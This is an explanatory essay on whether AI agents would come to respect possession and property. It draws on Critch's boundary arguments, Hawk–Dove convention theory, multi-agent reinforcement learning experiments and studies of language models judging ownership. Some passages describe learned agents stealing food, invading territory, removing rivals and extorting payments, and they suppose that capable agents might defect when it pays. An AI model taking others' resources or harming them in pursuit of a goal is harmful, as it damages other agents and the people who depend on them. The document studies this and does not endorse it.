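Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, observes that living systems need and maintain boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, the fence a family sometimes has, or an office network's firewall. Critch thinks boundaries could fill a gap in theories of bargaining, which usually assume that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail. In practice, one side can often make the other's fallback worse, for example by threatening an attack. A fallback is secure only if something protects it, as a home protects people who walk away from an argument.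 To find the fallback, Critch would ask whether a physical barrier already separates the two sides, then whether they have a custom of respecting it. If neither exists, he would ask whether they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which side they would be on.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary as something that separates the inside of a system from its environment. The system perceives through one part of the boundary and acts through another. The boundary is intact to the extent that influences pass in and out only through these parts. The system also makes decisions that maintain this arrangement, and systems that do so should become common because they last longer. Critch then explicitly speculates that when many such systems live together, they tend to develop shared ways of respecting boundaries. He suspects someone could prove a theorem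 about this, but does not offer a proof.

Even if Critch is right, a holding differs from a boundary. The contest models are about things that can pass from one contestant to another, such as a sunlit patch, which is not part of the butterfly that perches on it. Critch's example of a fence around a yard is closer to these cases, but a fence already marks what its owner claims.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a 2023 post that builds on Critch's work, suggests how such norms could spread. If a poker table tolerates tricks, such as pretending to have matched a bet, honest players leave for a stricter one. Groups that respect boundaries therefore attract members and outcompete the rest. This depends on the stricter table being able to keep cheats out, since they have good reason to follow the honest players there.

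### What very different civilisations would say about stealing

Critch makes a different argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026). The essay extends Schelling's problem of two people trying to meet without communicating. Suppose members of many civilisations must each say whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot communicate, and all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. They have nothing in common except what any successful civilisation would have learned.

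Critch defines stealing as crossing another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to argue that stealing is bad. Anything with plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are, so most civilisations, weighted by population, probably have norms against stealing.
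2. It is hard to argue that stealing is good. If every part of a civilisation had to guard its supplies against every other part, it would have less left for anything else.
3. This difference is easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and general, while a defence of it needs special circumstances.
4. Anyone trying to match the others will expect them to notice the difference too. That makes "bad" the obvious choice, and each person's confidence in it gives the others more reason to choose it.
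5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

The argument concerns what agents would answer, and Critch says explicitly that they might not act accordingly, so an agent could correctly answer that stealing is bad and then steal. He recalls communities where people trying to match each other's answers would have called sex before marriage bad, although most of them were having it. Calling stealing bad also allows exceptions, since it means only that theft counts against a plan. In *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post about norms that distant civilisations might share, Critch writes that he strongly suspects AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

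A simple argument can also mislead people about what others will say. In one of Critch's examples, 20% of a population answers "bad" and 10% answers "good", both for simple reasons, while the other 70% answers "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knew only the simple reasons would guess "bad", although 80% say "good". Critch accepts that he cannot rule out some complex argument for stealing, though attempts to construct one usually seem to fail.

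A bigger difficulty for a theory of ownership is that the argument depends heavily on how stealing is defined. Critch does not count predation or parasitism as stealing where everyone expects them, because they then upset no expectations. The same exception would cover an anti-Bourgeois population. If everyone expects newcomers to take over, a takeover is not stealing, and an owner that refused to leave would upset expectations. Operating systems follow a similar rule when they interrupt a running program to give another its turn on the processor.

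The argument therefore gives agents a good reason to want settled expectations about who gets what, but those expectations need not favour the current holder. Critch could reply that constant takeovers would ruin long-term plans, but as with the infinite regress, this depends on how much each takeover wastes.

### Objections from readers

One reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that the question combines two kinds of theft. A civilisation that raids its neighbours might agree that stealing from its own members is bad but that stealing from outsiders is good.

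Critch replied that theft between groups is theft at a larger scale. Groups can belong to a society that gains from trade and suffers from raids, so the same argument applies to them. Very large civilisations also count for more in the population he has in mind, and they need norms that work at every scale. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders, the common answer might be outsiders.

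He explains in his reply why a norm between groups would be useful, but not how groups would come to follow it. The reader pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between individuals. Agents built by rival companies could face the same problem.

Wei Dai, another reader, doubted that stealing would matter to every civilisation. People who program with AI agents routinely shut down an agent that has gone wrong and reclaim its resources without asking. A civilisation whose agents all served one central intelligence might treat them all this way. It might approve of taking without permission, because asking wastes time, or never consider it a moral question. Dai suggested that humans care about stealing because they cannot give one another the same goals, and because a thief cannot create loyal helpers to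 make full use of what they seize.

Critch answered that if a controller constantly redirects an agent's work, it makes more sense to treat the two as one agent. He also explained that he had started from the theory of boundaries and chosen "stealing" as the word for taking things out of someone else's boundary, not because humans care about stealing.

Treating a controller and its agents as one is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because many AI systems would then have no holdings of their own for others to respect. A third reader similarly pointed out that today's coding agents have no resource boundaries or rights, so reclaiming their resources is not stealing by Critch's definition.

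### What the contest models require of artificial agents

The contest models describe behaviour, so they could supply what Critch's argument leaves out. They assume that contestants face many similar contests, that the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize, and that both sides recognise the same roles. They also need a shared process of selection or learning through which successful strategies spread.

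Artificial agents could easily face many similar contests, since copies of one program might compete for computing time thousands of times a day. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how norms can emerge from repeated local interactions between agents that adapt to each other. But an agent that keeps no record from one task to the next will not adapt unless its developer changes it.

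Some of the things they hold would also not fit the Hawk–Dove game. If one agent copies another's data, the original holder still has it. With V = 4, two agents that share a file may get 4 each instead of 2, so they have nothing to fight over. Copying a trading strategy that is valuable only while secret does harm the holder, but the holder's readiness to fight will not deter a copier that expects to go unnoticed.

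Fights may also harm software much less than they harm animals. An agent that loses a dispute over computing time may lose only a few seconds of work, and its operator can restart it from a saved copy. If the computing time is worth 4 and the penalty for losing a fight is 1, every agent should escalate. A platform could increase the penalty by suspending agents that interfere with others, but the platform's rules would then protect the holder.

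Large differences in power also weaken deterrence, because a much stronger intruder gains by attacking even a determined owner. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* made the related point that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to follow shared norms.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge lists roughly equal power, repeated dealings and reputation among the conditions under which rules such as "thou shalt not steal" evolve. Where power is unequal, weaker agents can still restrain a stronger one by joining forces, because an agent stronger than any single rival may be weaker than all of them combined. But Millidge suggests that very capable agents might work out case by case when defection would benefit them, instead of following a general rule. If so, greater capability could make agents less respectful of holdings.

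It may be unclear who is the owner and who is the intruder. A rented server stands in one company's building, another company pays for it, and anyone with the password can use it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers who should own AI software that runs by itself and cannot be traced to a creator. If the software is on a server that one person or organisation uses exclusively, the article favours accession, the rule by which Hume's gardener owns the fruit. If it is in the cloud, the article generally favours the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. Even lawyers designing a system from scratch therefore need different tests depending on where the software runs.

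Separately built agents may also lack a shared process for arriving at the same rule. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) imagines independent agents on the open internet with no common protocol, norms or way to resolve disputes, and does not count them as a society. Each developer's agents might learn a convention that works among themselves but fails with other developers' agents, just as Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois each work within their own population but fail when mixed.

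Human writing could give agents a common background. Millidge argues that language models understand human values well because people have written so much about those values. This is a good reason to expect such models to recognise ordinary ideas of property. But they would have learned those ideas from humans, so their behaviour would not be evidence about capable agents in general.

Developers could instead agree on priority rules in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed such "social laws" for artificial agents in 1995, though *Agentic AI* (2025) questions how anyone would enforce them across separate networks around the world.

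### One computing slot, two owners

Suppose two developers each build an agent that plays Bourgeois. One agent treats whoever first requested a computing slot as its owner, and the other treats whoever is running in it as the owner. The first agent requests a slot at 9:00 but has to wait for a file. The second requests the same slot at 9:05 and starts at once. When the file arrives at 9:10, each agent is the owner by its own rule, so both escalate, perhaps by repeatedly shutting down each other's programs. With V = 4 and C = 10, each can expect to lose 3.

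Both agents can also give way by mistake, if the one that requested the slot first treats the running agent as the owner and the running agent treats the first requester as the owner.

Agents may not correct the problem through experience. Suppose half of all agents use each definition, and the definitions point to different owners in half of all disputes. Then, a quarter of the time, an agent that considers itself the owner faces an opponent that will also fight. This is below V/C (40%), so the agent does best to keep fighting. One dispute in eight becomes a fight, and the average payoff is about 1.4 instead of 2.

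An agent could do better by checking both definitions and giving way whenever they disagreed, since it would face a determined opponent half the time in those cases. Alternatively, if one definition became more common, agents using it would do better, and other developers would have a reason to adopt it. The company that runs the computers could solve the problem sooner by publishing a single definition.

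### How strong a claim the arguments support

The claim that capable agents would respect holdings can mean that they will settle contests by some cue, that this cue will be possession, or that the holder will keep the contested resource.

There is a reasonable case that agents will use some cue if they meet often, fights are costly and both sides can see their roles. Selten's theorem rules out a stable mixture under those conditions, and Critch argues that agents also benefit from settled expectations. But software agents could settle a dispute by comparing serial numbers or drawing a random number, which may be easier than establishing who possesses an account. They may also fail to agree on any cue, as many populations did in Herrmann and Skyrms's simulation.

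The case for possession in particular depends on what the agents are competing for. It is obvious who possesses a tool in a robot's grip, but much less obvious who possesses a file with many copies or a slot whose ownership two agents define differently.

The claim that a convention based on possession will favour the holder is closest to what most people mean by respecting holdings, and it has the least support. Anti-Bourgeois agents also use possession as a cue, and Critch's definition of stealing does not exclude their rule. Something else must favour the holder, such as the holder's higher stake or the waste caused by a takeover.

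## What learning agents and language models do about possession

Simulations can test whether agents that start with no idea of ownership come to favour the holder. Most populations learned to favour the intruder in one such test, which Michael Foley, Patrick Forber, Rory Smead and Christoph Riedl describe in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*. Their agents learn by reinforcement, so an action becomes more likely each time it brings a reward.

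In each round, every agent visits one other agent and the two play a Hawk–Dove game. An agent can learn to act one way as host and another way as visitor. In one version, the payoffs were:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dove** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each agent keeps a weight for every action and chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight. After each game, the agent shrinks all its weights by 1% and adds the payoff to the weight of the action it took. For example, a host that starts with a weight of 1 for each action and earns 0.2 by playing Dove then has weights of 0.99 for Hawk and 1.19 for Dove, so it will play Dove about 55% of the time in the next game.

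When agents visited each other at random, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois emerged equally often. When they also learned whom to visit, anti-Bourgeois was by far the most common outcome, in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

Suppose one host plays Hawk 90% of the time and another only 10%. A visitor that plays Hawk averages 0.1 with the first host and 0.9 with the second. A visitor that plays Dove averages 0.24 and 0.56. All visitors therefore learn to prefer the second host and to play Hawk against it. The second host earns 0.2 by yielding to a Hawk and nothing by fighting, so it learns to yield even more often.

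At first, this produces a few popular hosts that always give way. Agents occasionally choose at random, so eventually one popular host visits another. Because the other yields, the visiting host learns to play Hawk as a visitor while still playing Dove at home. This is the anti-Bourgeois rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it too. The rule emerged less often when agents were slower to learn whom to visit, which supports this explanation.

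Both rules give a pair the same total payoff of 1.2. But only visitors choose where to go, so their choices favour the rule that gives visitors the higher payoff. Bourgeois became the more common outcome only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

Foley and colleagues conclude that respect for ownership is probably not mainly a convention. If it were, and animals could choose whom to approach, intruders should usually win. They argue that holding a territory must have substantial value of its own, since owners usually win.

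### Whether a host is an owner

Unlike a territory owner, a host in this model that gives way keeps its place and receives the next visitor as before, much as someone who serves a guest the best food still owns the house. No agent is evicted or has to wait for a vacancy, so the infinite regress of takeovers cannot begin. Foley and colleagues accept that a shortage of territories could change the result, and suggest that their model may explain customs of hospitality.

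The second difference is that hosts benefit from visits. A host that yields earns at least 0.2 from each visitor, but it earns nothing if nobody comes, whereas a territory owner would usually prefer to be left alone. In Hinsch and Komdeur's model of theft, intruders also learned to avoid aggressive owners, but there their avoidance made aggression worthwhile by preventing later thefts. Foley's agents cannot learn that aggression has this benefit, because they count only the payoffs from visits that take place.

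The same habit of avoiding aggressive hosts can therefore lead to opposite conventions. An agent that sells a service and needs customers is more like Foley's hosts, while an agent guarding scarce computing time is more like an owner facing thieves. The simulation is thus weak evidence about territories, but better evidence against the assumption that learning agents will favour the holder whenever a convention would be useful.

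### Territories that agents learned to defend

Foley's agents chose between two ready-made actions, whereas agents in earlier work at the AI company DeepMind had to discover how to defend anything. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put twelve agents on a map where they earned rewards by collecting apples. Each agent was controlled by a small neural network that learned by trial and error. Apples grew back faster where more of them remained, and never grew back where agents had taken them all. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps of a 1,000-step game.

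At first, the agents learned not to use the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they wiped out the apples, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. Later they learned to remove each other, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment and allowed the apples to recover.

When only one of the twelve agents could use the beam, that agent formed a territory. It stayed in a small area, drove the others out and left enough apples for more to grow. The others stripped the rest of the map of apples and earned less.

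Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and added walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. If one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Extra entrances or an open map removed this early advantage.

These results agree with the idea of economic defensibility, that a territory is worth claiming if it is easy to guard. They are not evidence of respect for possession, because the beam physically removed the other agents. The successful agent was the first to learn a useful skill, which it could reuse in each new game, but it was not necessarily the first to arrive.

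### Agents with different tastes

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied something close to the question of whether agents with different goals can agree on any convention. Their 24 agents eat berries of five colours, and each earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, so everyone would benefit from planting a single colour, but the agents have different favourites.

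In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and three smaller groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred other colours. Each group began by planting the colour it preferred. The group that preferred blue later switched to planting red, and then the group that preferred yellow did too. When the agents were split into four groups of six with different preferences, they attacked each other more and ate fewer berries than when they all preferred the same colour.

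Agents with different goals can therefore learn a shared convention, even without reasoning about what the others want. But a large group may have to start it, and the result suits that group best. Agreement was also incomplete, because once about 58% of the berries were the same colour, agents did better to harvest and leave further planting to others. The convention was about colour, not ownership, so it shows only that one obstacle to a common rule can be overcome.

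### The Melting Pot territory games

Both experiments led to games in Melting Pot, a collection of tests for groups of learning agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes versions of the apple game with rooms that one agent can defend or that need two defenders. It also includes the berry game, with one test in which four agents that prefer red join twelve that persistently plant green. The newcomers do best to give up red.

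The territory games in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) come closer to property. Players claim walls by painting them in their own colours. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then has a 1% chance of producing a reward at each step. Paint marks a claim even when the painter is elsewhere, as the two stones on a pile of driftwood do in the Yorkshire village. Players can also fire a beam that destroys a wall in two hits. Two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the game and cancel all its claims.

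An agent that paints over a rival's wall must wait 25 steps for the paint to dry, which loses it a quarter of one reward on average. If 800 steps remain, the wall should still produce nearly eight rewards. The takeover therefore wastes only about 3% of the wall's value, far too little for the infinite regress to protect the holder, so protection has to come mainly from the beam.

In the version called Rooms, each player starts in its own room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the territory. A player that leaves to invade another room leaves its own undefended, so one invasion can set off more. In Inside Out, five players enter a maze that changes with every game and must settle their borders without talking. One test adds an aggressive newcomer that often invades its neighbours. Another adds a player that does nothing, so the others can easily remove it and may then fight over its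 share.

Agents score well in these tests by earning high rewards, whether they respect borders or invade successfully, so a good score is not evidence that they respect claims. Researchers were still working with these games in 2025, when *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) described both Inside Out and the apple game with rooms.

### Learned trade and tolerated theft

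Agents can also learn to protect what they hold when fighting is impossible. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents to gather fruit and greens by day and return to a campfire at night. Agents earned a reward of 1 per step for eating both foods at once and 0.1 for eating only one. They could pick up food or drop it for anyone to take, but could not take food that another agent was carrying.

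In four of the five main trials, the agents formed pairs and learned to trade. Each dropped half a unit of food, and then they swapped places to collect each other's food. They stood far enough apart that either could recover its own food if the other tried to cheat. When the researchers took control of an agent and made it cheat, its partner took the food back every time.

Outsiders were more successful at stealing. When the researchers controlled an agent from another pair, they stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs refused to trade with an outsider nearby, while others ignored it. The agents had learned to guard food from a familiar partner but had not learned a general rule against taking what others had put down.

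In the fifth trial, one agent regularly left some greens for another before trading with a third. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the greens, the agent that usually received them interfered with the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would take more effort than the food is worth. Here, leaving the greens let the agent trade without interference. An agent gains about 4.5 in reward from half a unit of food that completes a meal, and loses at most 0.5 by giving half a unit away.

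The pattern appeared in 4 of 15 trials, ten of which had unequal amounts of the two foods. Paying a troublemaker to leave resembles the trade possible under anti-Bourgeois, in which an owner pays an intruder to go. Agents can therefore avoid conflict without respecting what others hold, by making payments that reward interference.

### How language models judge ownership

A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about property before it enters any contest. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, compared the resulting judgements with people's. They wrote 42 disputes and asked 108 people in China and 24 language models, some released that summer, to divide 100 points among the claimants, giving more points to those with stronger claims to ownership.

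The researchers measured how similar two answers were by how few points would have to move to make them match. For example, 30 points would have to move to turn 70–30 into 40–60, so the similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was also 0.70 between two people and between a person and a model, but it was 0.83 between two models.

Models also split ownership more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (all claimants get equal shares), models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51. With two claimants, a 76–24 split would score about 0.80 and an 89–11 split about 0.50.

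The difference was clear in a dispute over a piece of amber. One person digs it out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it away before they can pick it up. A second person later finds it and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the second person, as the rule of capture in *Pierson v. Post* would. The models formed two groups. One typically gave the first discoverer 60 points, and the other typically gave 30.

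People and models also disagreed about how much public recognition should matter when someone had kept another person's property for a long time. Models gave the current holder about 16 points more in a case where others had come to see the holder as the owner than in a comparable case, while people gave the holder about 4 points less. The cases differed in other ways too, so public recognition may not be the only cause.

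A divided answer does not settle a contest over something that only one agent can use, even if it is fair. If each agent fights whenever it thinks its own claim is stronger, the two groups of models could clash over the amber, with an agent from the first group fighting as the discoverer and one from the second as the finder. If they swapped roles, both would give way.

The models' judgements were very similar, which suggests that such clashes would be less common between models than between agents whose judgements varied as much as people's do. However, Xiao and colleagues tested how models judge a dispute, not how they act when they stand to gain from it. A model could judge that someone else owns the amber and still take it. The instructions also differed slightly, in that only those for people included a reminder that owning a thing is not the same as holding it.

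### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language models can develop conventions that nobody gave them. In their experiments, agents met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. The groups settled on one word, and sometimes favoured a particular word even when individual agents had no preference.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to groups of different sizes. All agents in a group used the same model and remembered only their most recent encounters. To simulate large groups, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history of recent encounters.

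Small groups could settle on either word by chance, but large groups nearly always settled on the same one. With one model and one pair of words, the smallest groups shown settled on that word in about 63% of runs, and the largest did so in all runs. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

When groups of 24 agents chose between "her" and "his", those using two of the models favoured "her" and those using the other two favoured "his". The four models had almost the same preferences when tested alone, so testing a single agent may not reveal which convention a large group will adopt.

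Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois are similarly two equally good rules. A large population using one language model might always settle on one rule, while a population using another model always settled on the opposite one. But both agents in the word game benefit from agreeing on either word, whereas each party to an ownership dispute wants the rule that favours its own side, so the parties may be slower to agree.

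### Agents that have never met

Agents from different developers may have no chance to learn a convention together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in this situation. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. The second player sees only the light and must guess the animal. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead remove a wall so that the second sees the animal, which leaves the pair with 5.

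The light works perfectly if both players know what it means, but nothing in the game determines its meaning. If strangers are equally likely to use the same code or opposite codes, signalling earns them 0 on average, so they should remove the wall. Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each called its choice the usual or natural one.

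Telling models that they were playing with an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information but only about 5% of the time with it, apparently because it predicted that its copy would share a code with it. More capable models were not consistently better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2, while two small models usually made the safe choice.

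The same mistake could occur in an ownership dispute, such as the one over a computing slot, if each agent considers its own definition of "owner" the natural one. Possession of a physical object should cause fewer problems, because human writing gives possession a much clearer meaning than it gives a light.

After Hayler and colleagues gave all agents the same short set of written principles for coordinating with strangers, the agents consistently removed the wall. Developers could similarly agree on what their agents should do when definitions of ownership conflict. However, all the games were cooperative, so the agents had no reason to interpret the principles in their own favour.

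### Learned from people or from the contest

Language models might respect possession because they learned to from human writing, or because doing so earns them higher payoffs in the contests they face. Only the second cause is relevant to Critch's claim that civilisations with no shared history would condemn stealing. Foley's agents learned from payoffs alone, and they mostly came to favour the intruder.

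Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of payoffs by changing the words and keeping the payoffs the same. Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", and also translated their game into German. Both changes altered how models played. Flint and colleagues' results also varied between pairs of words with identical payoffs. The wording of a contest can therefore greatly affect how agents play it.

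None of these experiments puts language models in a Hawk–Dove game with an owner and an intruder. Melting Pot has a game with Hawk–Dove payoffs, but no player starts as the owner. The payoffs for fighting and giving way aren't fixed in its territory games, which do have owners.

The experiment in Rome, where possession never led people to an anti-Bourgeois convention, could be adapted to test whether language models learn deference to owners from human writing or develop it during the contest. Some groups of models would play as "owner" and "intruder", and others would play the same roles under invented names. If the models had learned deference from human writing, they should favour the owner from the first round, but only when they recognised the roles. If the contest itself produced the convention, groups using invented names should also settle on a rule, though some might favour the intruder.

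Researchers could also test agents with a prize worth more than the harm from losing a fight. Agents that follow payoffs should then stop deferring to owners, while agents that follow a learned custom might continue. The researchers would have to disguise the game well, because a capable model could identify Hawk–Dove from its payoffs and draw on training text in which the owner usually wins.
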